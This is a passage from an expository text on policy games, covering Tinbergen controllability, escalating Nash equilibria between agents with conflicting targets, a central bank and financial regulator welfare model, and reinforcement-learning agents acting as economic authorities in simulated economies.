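Setting the slope of each loss to zero gives *u*₁ = (1 − *y*)/*c* and *u*₂ = −*y*/*c*. Adding the two efforts gives *y* = (1 − 2*y*)/*c*, so *y* = 1/(2 + *c*). The agents now have a single Nash equilibrium:

| Effort cost *c* | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Outcome | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
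|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.333 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 5.24 | −4.76 | 0.476 | 3.02 | 2.49 |
| 0.01 | 50.2 | −49.8 | 0.498 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| 0.001 | 500.2 | −499.8 | 0.500 | 250.5 | 250.0 |

Ignoring signs, the two efforts add up to 1/*c*, so total effort grows without limit as the cost *c* falls toward zero. A lower cost also leaves both agents worse off, because they use so much more effort. At a cost of 0.1, both would be better off if neither acted, since agent 1 would then lose 1 and agent 2 nothing. If they instead minimised their combined loss, each would make an effort of 0.244. The outcome would be 0.488, almost the same as when each minimises its own loss, but their losses would be only 0.27 and 0.24.

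Stressing the target's importance to both agents makes the contest worse. The effort cost and the weight on the target affect the agents' efforts only through their ratio, so multiplying both agents' weights by ten has the same effect as dividing the effort cost by ten. Bringing the target values closer together reduces the efforts in proportion, but a low effort cost can cancel this reduction. With target values of 0.1 and 0 and an effort cost of 0.01, the efforts are still about 5 and −5.

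The agents also take longer to settle when effort is penalized less. If they take turns, each round closes 17% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium when the penalty is 0.1, but only 2% when it is 0.01. At the lower penalty, someone who watched only the first few rounds could hardly tell the contest from one that never ends.

### Agents with enough instruments to control their targets

Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett generalised this example in a series of papers by applying Tinbergen's counting rule to each agent separately. An agent with at least as many independent instruments as targets can bring all of its targets to its preferred values, whatever the other agents do.

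Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005) proved in *Non-neutrality of economic policy* that if one agent controls its targets and an equilibrium exists, the other agents cannot influence the targets they dispute with it. In the example, suppose agent 1 has no penalty on effort, while agent 2 still has a penalty of 0.1 times its effort squared. Agent 2 then has two concerns, the outcome and its own effort, but only one instrument. In equilibrium, agent 2's effort is −10, agent 1's is 11, and the outcome is exactly 1. If agent 2's target value fell to −1, its effort would double to −20, agent 1's would rise to 21, and the outcome would still be 1.

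Agent 2 loses 11 in the original version of this contest but would lose only 1 if it committed to making no effort. It still makes an effort because it takes agent 1's effort of 11 as given, and giving up against that effort would leave the outcome at 11. Nordhaus's treasury was in the same position when it borrowed extra.

If two agents both control a target and want different values of it, no Nash equilibrium exists. Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, prove this for a model in which people form expectations about future policy. The reasoning is easiest to follow without expectations. An agent's best response satisfies

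*C*′*Q*(*y* − *ȳ*) = 0

where *C* contains the effects of its instruments on its targets, *Q* contains the weights on those targets, and *ȳ* contains its target values. If the agent has as many independent instruments as targets and gives every target some weight, the only solution is *y* = *ȳ*. Two such agents would each require the shared target to equal their own value, which is impossible if the values differ. The weights have dropped out, so a designer cannot solve the problem by adjusting them, short of setting one to zero.

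Acocella and Di Bartolomeo suggest that the same inconsistency can arise when one agent moves first, but it does not in the example where effort carries no penalty. If agent 1 has to fix its effort before agent 2 responds, agent 2 cancels that effort and gets an outcome of 0, so agent 1 gains nothing by making any. A fixed order of moves therefore ends the escalation, but it lets the agent that moves last decide the outcome alone.

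The 2008 paper applies the theorems to a central bank and a government that each have one instrument and may care about inflation, output or both. If both care only about inflation and want different rates, no equilibrium exists. If the bank cares only about inflation and the government only about output, each gets exactly what it wants. If both care about both targets, neither can control them with its one instrument, and an equilibrium can exist. Giving each of two agents a single target is therefore the best choice when their targets differ and the worst when they want different values of the same target.

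Di Bartolomeo and colleagues list the United States in the 1970s and Japan in the 1990s among the cases where the government and the central bank had the same overriding concern, so there was no equilibrium. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Real governments and central banks also worry about debt, elections and financial markets, any of which can give them a reason to stop.

### Counting the whole group's instruments

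An equilibrium may also fail to exist when no single agent can control all the targets by itself. *The existence of Nash equilibria in n-player LQ-games* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) proves that when agents share the same targets but want different values for them, a Nash equilibrium exists only if the agents together have no more independent instruments than there are independent targets.

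Suppose the retailer adds a pricing agent, and all three agents now care about both availability and tied-up cash. Each has one instrument, so none controls both targets. Each agent's best response imposes one condition on the two outcomes, which is a line on a graph of availability against cash. The original two agents' lines usually cross, and the crossing point is their equilibrium. The third agent's line will almost never pass through that point, so adding an agent can destroy an equilibrium even if the existing agents do not change.

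Separate agents use the extra instrument against each other, but a central planner would benefit from the freedom it adds. A planner who minimises a weighted sum of the agents' losses can fix the extra instrument at any value and solve for the other two. In the case with two efforts and one outcome, a planner who weighted both agents equally would choose an outcome of 0.5 and could reach it with any efforts that add up to 0.5.

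The count is necessary but not sufficient. It also shows why a contest in which one agent controls every target can end only if its opponents have some other concern. If they care only about the same targets, the controlling agent already has as many instruments as the count permits, and any instrument an opponent holds exceeds the limit. The earlier contest that ended with efforts of 11 and −10 had an equilibrium because agent 2's effort cost counted as an additional target.

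### Agreed values and spare instruments

Dixit and Lambertini showed that authorities with the same target values reach them without coordination. But if the agents have more instruments than targets, they have to settle on one of many combinations of instrument settings. Acocella and colleagues describe this as a coordination failure without a conflict.

Suppose both agents want an outcome of 1 and effort is free. Any two efforts that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, but neither agent knows which combination the other is aiming for. If both start at zero and respond simultaneously, each makes an effort of 1 and the outcome is 2. Each then sees that the other's effort is enough on its own and cuts its own effort to zero. The outcome keeps jumping between 0 and 2, though both agents want the same outcome. If each agent corrected only half the gap, they would reach an outcome of 1 in a single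 step.

*The existence of Nash equilibria in n-player LQ-games* gives an international example that goes back to Mundell. Every country's payments surplus is another country's deficit, so the balances of *n* countries add up to zero and only *n* − 1 of them are independent. But there are *n* instruments, one for each country. The paper says at one point that this game has no equilibrium even if every country wants a balance of zero. Elsewhere it says, more accurately, that infinitely many combinations of instruments produce the agreed outcome and nothing selects one of them.

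If one country fixes its instrument in advance, the number of remaining instruments matches the number of targets, and the other countries can work out how to set theirs. An international institution could also choose the combination of settings. The paper argues that history confirms this, since trade policy was stable under American leadership in the 1950s and 1960s and chaotic in the 1930s. Those decades differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A company can apply the remedy more easily, by freezing one agent's lever or telling each agent what share of any gap to correct. When the agents want different values of the same target, freezing a lever also ends the escalation, but it means the designer has chosen whose value prevails.

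### Costs, limits and uncertainty

Strictly, the result that no equilibrium exists applies only when instruments are free and unlimited. In the theory, a cost on using an instrument counts as one more target, so an agent with such a cost can never control all its targets. A quadratic cost on every instrument guarantees an equilibrium, however small the cost. Acocella and colleagues warn economists against adding these costs for convenience when the agents do not bear them. In the table of efforts, an equilibrium exists at a cost of 0.001, but the agents reach it only with efforts of about 500 in opposite directions.

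A hard limit on the instruments also creates an equilibrium. If effort is free but neither agent can exceed 10 in either direction, agent 1 ends at 10 and agent 2 at −10, and the target settles at 0, the value agent 2 wants. If agent 1's limit is raised to 11, the target settles at 1, the value agent 1 wants. Software agents with almost free actions usually have limits of this kind, such as a spending cap or a maximum number of requests. The limits then determine the value of the disputed target, even if whoever set them was thinking only about the budget.

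The theorems also assume that the agents know exactly how their instruments work. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo note that the results generally fail without this knowledge, and they cite William Brainard's 1967 analysis of policy under uncertainty. In the example, suppose each agent knows the average effect of its effort but is unsure of the true effect, with a standard deviation of 32%. Larger efforts then make the outcome more variable, so an agent that minimises its expected loss acts as if that loss included a penalty of about 0.1 times its effort squared. If better data reduce the standard deviation to 10%, the multiplier falls to 0.01 and the efforts rise from about 5 to about 50. More accurate knowledge of the effect matrix can therefore intensify a conflict over target values.

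### Linear effects and quadratic losses

The theorems assume that each instrument's effect is constant. Acocella and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that economists often approximate nonlinear models with linear ones. But agents in an escalating contest move far from the point where such an approximation holds. When the theorems show that no equilibrium exists, the best interpretation is that the agents will leave the range in which anyone has measured their effects. What happens after that depends on the system.

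Quadratic losses give every agent an ideal value and penalise every deviation from it. Many agents, like the retailer's inventory agent, are instead told to maximise something. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo analyse losses in which some targets have no ideal value because more is always better. If an agent controls such a target, no equilibrium exists even without an opponent, since the agent can always reduce its loss by pushing the target higher.

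A designer can avoid the conflict without making the agents agree on one value by giving each agent a range of acceptable values, provided that the ranges overlap. If agent 1 accepts any outcome of at least 0.4 and agent 2 accepts any outcome up to 0.6, agent 1 raises any lower outcome to 0.4, and then both stop.

The results also extend to games that last for many periods. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, conclude that a government and a central bank with different inflation targets may have no equilibrium. They make an exception for targets that do not depend on their own past values, and say that the agents controlling such a target may disagree about it. This exception looks doubtful, since the two-effort example has such a target and no equilibrium when effort is free. The proof by Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2007),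 in *Existence and Policy Effectiveness in Feedback Nash LQ-Games*, requires agents to agree on the value of every target. They also note that an agent can often control a system over several periods with fewer instruments than targets. Counting instruments at a single moment may therefore miss some conflicts.

### A measure of internal conflict

Opposed efforts can be hard to notice because the outcome barely moves. A measure proposed by van de Poll (2026), in *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations*, compares the net effect of an organisation's activities with their total effect:

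*C* = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The measure is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For example, if three activities change a system's reliability by +3, −2 and −1, the net effect is 0, the total ignoring signs is 6, and the conflict is 1. The measure can also describe a single activity that helps some targets and harms others.

The measure has to use the two agents' actual contributions to the outcome, because per unit of effort both have an effect of +1 and would appear not to conflict at all. At a cost of 0.1, their contributions are 5.24 and −4.76. The net effect is 0.476 and the absolute values sum to 10, so the conflict is about 0.95. In general, the conflict is 2/(2 + *c*), where *c* is the cost, which gives 0.67 at a cost of 1 and 0.995 at a cost of 0.01.

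Van de Poll argues that organisations should reduce such conflict before they add effort or try to allocate it better. The two-agent example is consistent with this advice, since making effort ten times cheaper raises the agents' total effort from 10 to 100 but moves the outcome only from 0.476 to 0.498. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, though it mentions forthcoming evidence from several large organisations.

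The measure ignores the scale of a conflict, so contributions of 0.052 and −0.048 give nearly the same result as contributions a hundred times larger. It can also miss a disagreement. Suppose agent 1 wants an outcome of 11 and agent 2 wants 10, with an effort cost of 0.1. In equilibrium, agent 1 makes an effort of 10 and agent 2 makes none. The measured conflict is 0, although their target values are as far apart as before, because agent 1's effort alone produces the outcome agent 2 wants.

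The conflict measure also does not capture adjustment over time, since van de Poll leaves out learning, dynamics and strategic behaviour. For example, the two agents that both wanted an outcome of 1 and kept jumping between 0 and 2 never pushed in opposite directions, so their conflict is also 0.

When the measure covers several targets, it needs a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the result. An activity that improves speed by 2 and worsens compliance by 2 has a conflict of 1. If the organisation values speed three times as much as compliance, the effects become +6 and −2, and the conflict falls to 0.5.

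A high value does not always indicate waste, either. In the retailer's joint solution, the effects of the two instruments on availability (+5.1 and −3.1) give a conflict of 0.76. The firm needs these opposing effects to reach both its availability and cash targets. When the agents calculated separately, their first attempt gave 0.89. An organisation that tried to reduce the measure to zero would have to give up one of its targets, so it is more useful to compare a value with the one at the joint solution.

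## Central bank and financial regulator: what a second instrument is worth

Theorems can show that a missing instrument or a conflict between agents does harm, but not how much. *Tight Money-Tight Credit* (Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) measures both harms in a model economy where a central bank is responsible for inflation and a financial regulator for credit.

After the 2008 financial crisis, most economists agreed that policy should stabilise lending as well as prices, but they disagreed about who should do it. Vasco Cúrdia, Michael Woodford and Frank Smets, among others, argued that central banks should react to financial conditions even where a separate financial authority exists. Lars Svensson and Janet Yellen wanted a different authority to handle financial imbalances so that the central bank could concentrate on prices. A separate authority adds a second instrument, but also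 a second agent whose actions affect inflation.

### An economy with two faults

The detailed figures below come from a working version, *Tight Money-Tight Credit* (Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2018). The first fault in the paper's model economy is that prices are sticky. Each quarter a firm has a 26% chance of choosing a new price, so it chooses one about once a year. Stable inflation avoids the waste that occurs when inflation moves and some prices lag behind others, which leads customers to buy too much from some firms and too little from the rest.

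The second fault is in lending. Entrepreneurs borrow to buy capital, and a lender can check how a project turned out only by paying for an audit, which costs about 12% of what the project brings in. Lenders audit the borrowers who default. To limit these costs, they lend less than would be efficient, so capital earns more than the risk-free interest rate, and the difference is the credit spread.

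The shocks in the model change how widely the returns on entrepreneurs' projects vary. When returns vary more, more borrowers go bankrupt, lenders lend less and the spread widens. Entrepreneurs then buy less capital and its price falls, which reduces their wealth and makes lenders even more cautious. A typical shock raises the standard deviation of returns by 10% and takes almost six years to fade by half. Christiano, Motto and Rostagno, who proposed these risk shocks, attribute about 60% of the fluctuations in American output to them.

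The central bank sets the interest rate. The regulator sets a subsidy on lenders' income from loans, which households pay for through taxes.

### One rule or two

Carrillo and colleagues compare three policies. In the first, the interest rate reacts only to inflation. In the second, it also falls when the spread widens. In the third, the interest rate again reacts only to inflation, and the subsidy reacts to the spread. For each policy, they search for the reaction strengths that are best for households. An inflation reaction strength of 1.75 means the central bank raises its rate by about 1.75 points for each point of inflation above target.

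| | Reaction to inflation | Reaction to the spread | Welfare cost | Average spread, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, inflation only | 1.75 | none | 6.49% | 0.99% |
| Interest rate, inflation and spread | 1.27 | 0.36 | 5.23% | 0.65% |
| Interest rate for inflation, subsidy for spread | 1.27 | 2.43 | 3.85% | 0.18% |

The welfare cost of a policy is the share of consumption that households in an economy without shocks would have to give up permanently to be as badly off as they are under that policy. Using two rules lowers this cost by 264 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) compared with the first policy and by 138 compared with the second. For a household that would consume $50,000 a year without shocks, these differences are worth $1,320 and $690 a year.

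According to the 2021 article's abstract, welfare costs are "much larger" under either single rule than with two rules, but the abstract no longer gives the two figures. The article's *Online Technical Appendix* (Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2020) lists the same best reactions for all three policies, which suggests the underlying result did not change.

All three policies include a constant subsidy of about 1%, which would remove the spread if there were no shocks. The 264 and 138 basis points therefore measure only the value of varying the second instrument and exclude the value of the constant subsidy.

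These numbers are large compared with economists' usual estimate of the whole cost of business cycles, about 0.1% of consumption. The fluctuations themselves account for only 0.1 to 0.4 points of the welfare costs in the table. Nearly all the rest comes from lower average consumption, because repeated risk shocks raise the average spread and the average cost of audits. Under the first policy, investment is 7.5% lower than in the economy without shocks, compared with only 1.7% lower under two rules.

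### Why the interest rate cannot do both jobs

For small changes, the appendix reduces the credit market to one equation, which can be written as

*spread* = (0.055 × *leverage* + 0.040 × *risk*) / (1 + *a*)

Each variable is a percentage deviation from its normal level. Leverage is the value of entrepreneurs' capital relative to their own wealth, risk is the standard deviation of their returns, and *a* is how strongly the subsidy reacts to the spread. A 10% rise in risk directly adds 0.4 points to the spread if the subsidy doesn't react, but only 0.12 if *a* is 2.43. In the full simulations, which include the change in leverage, the spread rises by about 0.6 points under either single rule and by 0.13 with two rules.

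The interest rate does not appear in the equation, so it can move the spread only by changing leverage. It also strongly affects spending, so a rate cut large enough to lower the spread would push inflation above its target. The best single rule therefore reacts to the spread only weakly, and the welfare loss rises sharply if it reacts much more strongly. With two rules, the regulator can react more strongly than is optimal with little additional loss.

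Even when the interest rate has to serve both goals, making it react to the spread recovers 126 of the 264 basis points, nearly half. This supports Cúrdia and Woodford's advice for a country that has no second instrument. The second single rule has the same reaction to inflation as the two-rule policy, to two decimal places, and its main weakness is that it responds too little to credit. Carrillo and colleagues' description of both single rules as too tight on money and credit therefore fits the second only in part.

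If all prices were flexible, inflation would do no harm in this economy. That would leave one target, and either instrument could serve it.

### Two authorities that choose how strongly to react

The two-rule policy above assumes that someone sets both rules for the benefit of households. Carrillo and colleagues then let each authority choose its own reaction to minimise its own loss:

*L*(central bank) = Var(inflation) + Var(interest rate)
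*L*(regulator) = Var(spread) + Var(subsidy)

In this game, each authority decides once how strongly to react and keeps to that decision, whereas the treasury and central bank in Nordhaus's model chose the levels of their instruments.

As the regulator's subsidy reacts more strongly, the central bank's best reaction to inflation first weakens and then strengthens. When the subsidy reacts weakly, it gives demand too little support after a risk shock. A somewhat stronger subsidy provides some of the support the central bank would otherwise have to provide, so the bank does best by reacting less to inflation. Once the subsidy's reaction exceeds about 1.7, it supports demand too much, and further increases call for a stronger reaction to inflation from the bank.

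Economists call two choices strategic substitutes if raising one makes it worthwhile to lower the other, and strategic complements if raising one makes it worthwhile to raise the other. By that definition, the bank's reaction curve switches from showing substitutes to showing complements. Much of the working paper reverses these labels, because a stronger subsidy loosens credit while a stronger reaction to inflation tightens money. The regulator's curve also changes direction, at an inflation reaction of about 1.5, but it is much flatter.

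The next table compares the results with the best pair of rules and with the two single rules.

| | Reaction to inflation | Subsidy's reaction to the spread | Basis points below the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair for households | 1.27 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Cooperation, regulator's loss weighted 77% | 1.33 | 2.10 | 1 |
| Cooperation, equal weights | 1.41 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.12 | 1.69 | 30 |
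| One rule, inflation and spread | 1.27 | none | 138 |
| One rule, inflation only | 1.75 | none | 264 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the central bank reacts too strongly to inflation and the regulator too weakly to the spread. A risk shock raises inflation at first because lenders spend more on audits, so a central bank that reacts strongly raises interest rates while lenders are already cutting back. Its loss function leaves out the harm to credit. The regulator's loss function includes the variation in its own subsidy but not the investment that a more responsive subsidy would save. Each would gain by moving alone from the cooperative settings, the central bank by reacting more to inflation and the regulator by reacting less to the spread.

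The central bank and regulator conflict even though they have no target in common, partly because each also dislikes moving its own instrument. Counting the stability of each instrument as a target, there are four targets for two instruments. In the earlier example, having no common target was enough to prevent conflict between the treasury and central bank.

Letting one authority go first does not help either. The result is close to the Nash equilibrium if the regulator leads, while monetary policy is even tighter and households lose more if the central bank does.

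Even so, two instruments set by authorities that don't coordinate do much better than one instrument. Their Nash equilibrium is 108 basis points better than the single rule that reacts to both targets and 234 basis points better than the rule that reacts only to inflation. In this economy, the second instrument is worth roughly five to nine times as much as coordination.

### Giving both authorities the same objective

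If both authorities maximise household welfare, they arrive at the best pair of rules without coordinating, much as Dixit and Lambertini's authorities reached their shared targets. Carrillo and colleagues warn that giving both authorities the same objective seems simple but is "as complex as asking them to coordinate fully". The shared objective also has to be the right one, because when both authorities minimise the sum of all four variances, they agree with each other but settle on rules that are not the best for households.

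Two authorities that agree on an objective may still not reach the best outcome by that objective. Carrillo and colleagues tested the sum of variances, with adjusted weights, as the shared objective in an economy where the only shocks are to markups, the margins that firms add to their costs. They found three Nash equilibria. In the first, the reactions to inflation and the spread are 2.15 and 3.70, as under cooperation. They are 1.36 and 0.38 in the second, and 1.10 and zero in the third. Two authorities with identical goals could therefore get stuck with a subsidy that never moves, because neither would gain by changing its own rule alone. Here a fixed order of moves does help, since whichever authority leads will choose the cooperative settings.

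### What the ranking depends on

The value of the second instrument depends above all on which shocks hit the economy. If the shocks affect only productivity or government spending, the best subsidy does not react to the spread, and a second rule is worth nothing. After such shocks, firms want more labour and capital, which raises the income of the entrepreneurs who rent out capital. The extra income protects their wealth and keeps the spread from widening much.

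Markup shocks reduce firms' demand for capital, so the spread widens and the second rule is useful again. It then adds about 100 basis points, but failing to coordinate loses 123. By these rounded figures, one well-chosen interest-rate rule would do slightly better than two authorities acting separately, whereas under risk shocks the two authorities do better. When risk, markup, productivity and spending shocks are all present, at sizes that others had estimated from American data, the Nash equilibrium is 37 basis points below the best pair of rules.

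The ranking depends less on households' preferences. In the main version, people are strongly attached to their past level of consumption, which makes every shock more painful. When this attachment is much weaker, the average welfare costs fall to 1.5% with two rules and to 3.3% and 4.0% with one, but the gaps between the policies stay about the same.

The subsidy is also an unusually convenient instrument. It acts directly on the spread, and the taxes that finance it do not discourage work or investment. Real regulators mostly use tools such as capital requirements, which can have drawbacks of their own. In slides for a workshop at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Carrillo, Mendoza and colleagues (2017) add that their regulator supports lending after a shock but does nothing to discourage risky borrowing beforehand. Its rule roughly amounts to raising the subsidy when entrepreneurs' debt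 grows relative to their wealth, whereas a regulator worried about a credit boom would want to lower it.

The model also leaves out ways monetary policy could make a crisis more likely. For example, if returns on capital stay low, some borrowers may turn to projects that benefit them privately but have a higher risk of default. A central bank whose policy contributed to this would have a reason to consider financial stability even if a regulator had its own instrument.

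### Other models, and the case for one institution

Other researchers have found smaller gains from coordination. Carrillo and colleagues report that Angelini, Neri and Panetta studied a regulator that varies banks' capital requirements. This second instrument brought substantial benefits when financial shocks drove the economy, but coordination made little difference to output, inflation or credit. Van der Ghote found a gain from coordination of 0.21%. De Paoli and Paustian found negligible gains for shocks to productivity or to borrowers' wealth, but larger gains for markup shocks and when the authorities could not commit to future policies.

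Bodenstein, Guerrieri and LaBriola, however, found that the gains can be significant even with productivity shocks alone, in a model where each authority gives extra weight to its own target. The disagreement comes largely from assumptions about the shocks, the authorities' ability to commit, and how far their objectives differ from society's. It is also smaller than the words "modest" and "sizable" suggest, since Van der Ghote's "modest" gain is 21 basis points and the "sizable" one in the working paper is about 30.

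The evidence for a second instrument is more consistent. Kannan, Rabanal and Scott used a different model of credit and judged policies by the variance of their results, but ranked the three policies in the same order. The choice of signal also matters for a central bank with only one instrument. Quint and Rabanal found that reacting to credit growth improved welfare, while reacting to the ratio of credit to output did not.

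A single authority could set both rules, and in the model it would get the best result by construction if it set them for households' benefit. But merging the institutions does not guarantee a single objective. The Bank of England is responsible for both tasks but assigns them to separate committees, and Carrillo and colleagues note that these committees could still act strategically against each other.

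A single authority would also have to know which shocks it faced. If it believed it faced risk shocks, it would vary the subsidy strongly, but the best response to productivity shocks is to leave the subsidy alone. Blinder's argument for dividing control when nobody knows whose theory is right applies here too. The loss from coordination failure under risk shocks is 30 basis points, which is fairly small for protection against acting on the wrong theory.

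## AI agents as tax authority, central bank and pension fund in a simulated economy

Carrillo and colleagues used a model's equations to calculate the best rules for their central bank and regulator. An AI agent can instead look for a good rule by practising in a simulated economy. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its decision rule to collect more reward in total. The agent does not need to know the economy's equations, but it usually needs many simulated years of practice.

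### Three authorities and their rewards

Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, present a simulator that combines households, firms, banks and up to three public authorities. Households work, consume, save and invest. Firms turn labour and capital into goods, and the user can make them anything from small competitors to a monopoly. Each authority can follow a fixed rule, replay historical policy or learn. A learning authority has these instruments and rewards:

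| Authority | Instruments | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Tax rates, government spending | GDP growth, equality or household welfare, as the user chooses |
| Central bank | Interest rate, reserves that banks must hold | Inflation near 2% and growth near 5% |
| Pension authority | Retirement age, contribution rate, required growth of the fund | GDP growth |

Mi and colleagues describe the pension authority's goal as a sustainable fund, but its reward formula includes only GDP growth, not the fund's balance. If the user also rewards the tax authority for growth, the two agents have the same objective. The central bank's reward also depends on growth but has a 5% target, so it falls as growth rises above that level, while the other two agents' rewards keep rising. The formulas also use nominal GDP, so a rise in prices alone would count as growth.

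Leaving out growth, the central bank's reward is exp(−(π − 0.02)²), where π is inflation as a fraction. Raising inflation from 2% to 12% lowers this reward only from 1 to 0.99, so the agent gets little information about which interest rates keep inflation near 2%.

Spillovers in this economy can be large. In a separate experiment, raising the retirement age from 60 to 70 made the pension fund last 15 years longer. It also raised GDP and consumption, which the other authorities also influence, and lowered household welfare.

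### Six combinations of authorities

Mi and colleagues then ran the authorities together in an economy of 1,000 individuals who imitate behaviour recorded in a 2022 survey of American household finances. The tax authority followed the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets tax rates based on how strongly incomes respond to them. The central bank followed the Taylor rule, which raises the interest rate when inflation or output is too high. The pension authority followed an adjustment rule from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the sixth combination, a reinforcement learner replaced the pension rule.

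Mi and colleagues report that the tax authority and central bank helped each other. Together they made the economy last longer, reduced inequality and raised more revenue, though revenue is only plotted, without figures. Adding the pension rule to the tax rule improved welfare at first but lowered GDP and shortened the time the economy lasted. All three rules together did worst, but replacing the pension rule with a learning agent gave the best result.

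The detailed results in the paper's appendix support a different conclusion. They include two versions of the last combination, one trained with the learning algorithm DDPG and the other with PPO. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone equal) to 1.

| Authorities present | Years | GDP, billions | GDP per year | Welfare, millions | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 73 | 23.2 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
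| Tax | 68 | 23.4 | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Tax and central bank | 54 | 19.4 | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.41 |
| Tax and pension | 75 | 22.5 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| All three | 84 | 18.4 | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| All three, pension learns (DDPG) | 82 | 11.0 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| All three, pension learns (PPO) | 54 | 18.5 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.43 |

GDP and welfare appear to be totals over the whole run, since runs that ended within ten years have far smaller figures. The GDP-per-year column is calculated on that assumption. GDP per year somewhat favours short runs, because the simulated population ages and shrinks over time.

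By these figures, the economy lasted 54 years with both a tax authority and a central bank, a shorter time than with either alone. Inequality was lower than with the tax authority alone but higher than with the central bank alone. As the main account says, the three rules together produced the lowest GDP of any combination of fixed rules, but they also produced the longest-lasting economy and tied for the highest welfare. Whether the rules conflict therefore depends on which outcome the designer values.

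The effects of the rules also do not seem to be additive. Adding the central bank to the tax authority shortened the economy's life by 14 years, but adding it to the tax and pension authorities together lengthened the economy's life by 9 years, a pattern that a single fixed matrix of effects could not describe.

Other entries in the table suggest that a single run may not show much. Two runs in which all three authorities learned with PPO have identical labels, but one economy lasted 5 years and the other 54. In another pair of runs, replacing the central bank's Taylor rule with a learning agent changed none of the reported figures. Either the central bank had no influence in that setting or the table contains an error.

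### Better coordination or a stronger agent

Mi and colleagues say the learning pension agent improved results because it could adapt to the other authorities. Their published figures only partly support this. With DDPG, GDP and welfare fell and inequality rose. With PPO, GDP per year rose by more than half and inequality fell slightly, but the economy lasted 30 fewer years.

Even a clear improvement could come from the learner running pensions better than the rule did, rather than from better coordination. In an experiment where only the pension authority was active, a learner kept the fund solvent for 165 years, nearly 100 years longer than a policy based on the actual American retirement age of 67. Replacing the rule may also have changed the goal. The IMF rule adjusts pensions, while the learner's reward, as printed, is GDP growth, so the new objective alone could raise GDP.

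To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train one pension agent alone and another alongside the tax authority and central bank, giving both the same reward and amount of training. The experimenter would then test each agent alongside the other two authorities. Any advantage the second agent showed would come from having learned how the others behave. The benchmark of 33 configurations includes no learning pension agent on its own, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

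The choice of partner seems to matter. With the Saez tax and a DDPG pension agent, total GDP was 11.0 billion when the central bank followed the Taylor rule and 30.6 billion, the highest in the benchmark, when a language model set its policy. Both runs mix economic rules with AI agents, yet the Taylor rule run has less than half the GDP of any economy with a single authority. This counts against Mi and colleagues' conclusion that such mixtures consistently give superior results. When language models ran all three authorities, the economy lasted seven years. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

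### An economy in which everyone learns

In EconGym's six combinations, at most one agent learns. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024) simulates an economy in which two households, two firms, a central bank and a government all learn. Each run lasts 40 quarters.

Every type of agent has its own reward. Households gain from consumption and savings and lose from working. Firms earn their revenue minus wages and a penalty for unsold stock. The central bank's reward for each quarter is

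−(π − 1.02)² + 0.25*y*²

where π is the ratio of current prices to prices a year earlier and *y* is normalised production. The government maximises the sum of household rewards, with more weight on households that have little savings or are in debt. It sets the tax rate and decides how to divide a tenth of the revenue among households as credits. Firms set the prices that determine inflation, so the central bank can reach its inflation target only through other agents' decisions.

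Dwarakanath and colleagues compared two ways of training. In independent learning, all agents practise and change their rules at the same time, so each faces an environment that keeps shifting. The conditions under which such learners converge are strict, as the pairing tests for controllers showed. The other method, policy space response oracles (PSRO), proceeds in rounds:

1. Each type of agent trains a new rule while the others keep to their current rules.
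2. The simulator runs the new rules in combination with all those from earlier rounds and records every agent's total reward.
3. A solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table, in which agents may choose among their rules at random.
4. The equilibrium becomes the starting point for the next round.

Eight rounds took about seven hours, while independent learning took less than one. The number of combinations to simulate also grows quickly with each round.

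Dwarakanath and colleagues tested for equilibrium by letting one type of agent switch to the rule it had learned under the other method while the other types kept their rules. Regret is the gain from switching, and it is zero if switching does not help.

| | Households | Firms | Central bank | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0% | 5.33% | 0% | 0.06% |
| PSRO | 0% | 0% | 1.27% | 0% |

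Total regret was 0.22% of total reward for independent learning and 0.01% for PSRO. These totals combine rewards in different units, so each type of agent's regret is more informative. Those figures show that firms had an incentive to change their behaviour under independent learning, and the central bank had a smaller incentive to do so under PSRO.

This is a weak test of equilibrium, because it offers each type of agent only one alternative. Agents might gain much more from a rule that neither method found. The two firms also share one decision rule, as do the households, so they switch together and the test doesn't measure what one would gain by switching alone. A stricter test would train one agent to do as well as it can while all the others stay fixed. Even that could miss a profitable change if the training went badly.

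The training method also affected how the economy behaved. Inflation averaged 2% under both methods, but independent learning produced some quarters with very high inflation, as well as higher taxes. According to Dwarakanath and colleagues, high taxes made households work less, which led the government to raise taxes further to keep up its payments. With PSRO, households worked more and the government collected about the same revenue at lower rates. Both methods used the same rewards, so a designer who saw only the independent learners might blame the division of goals for a problem that came partly from training.

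### Separate and shared rewards

An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in Nordhaus's game. A direct way to test how to assign goals would be to train a tax authority and a central bank with separate rewards, then train them again in the same economy with a shared reward. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this and reported the difference.

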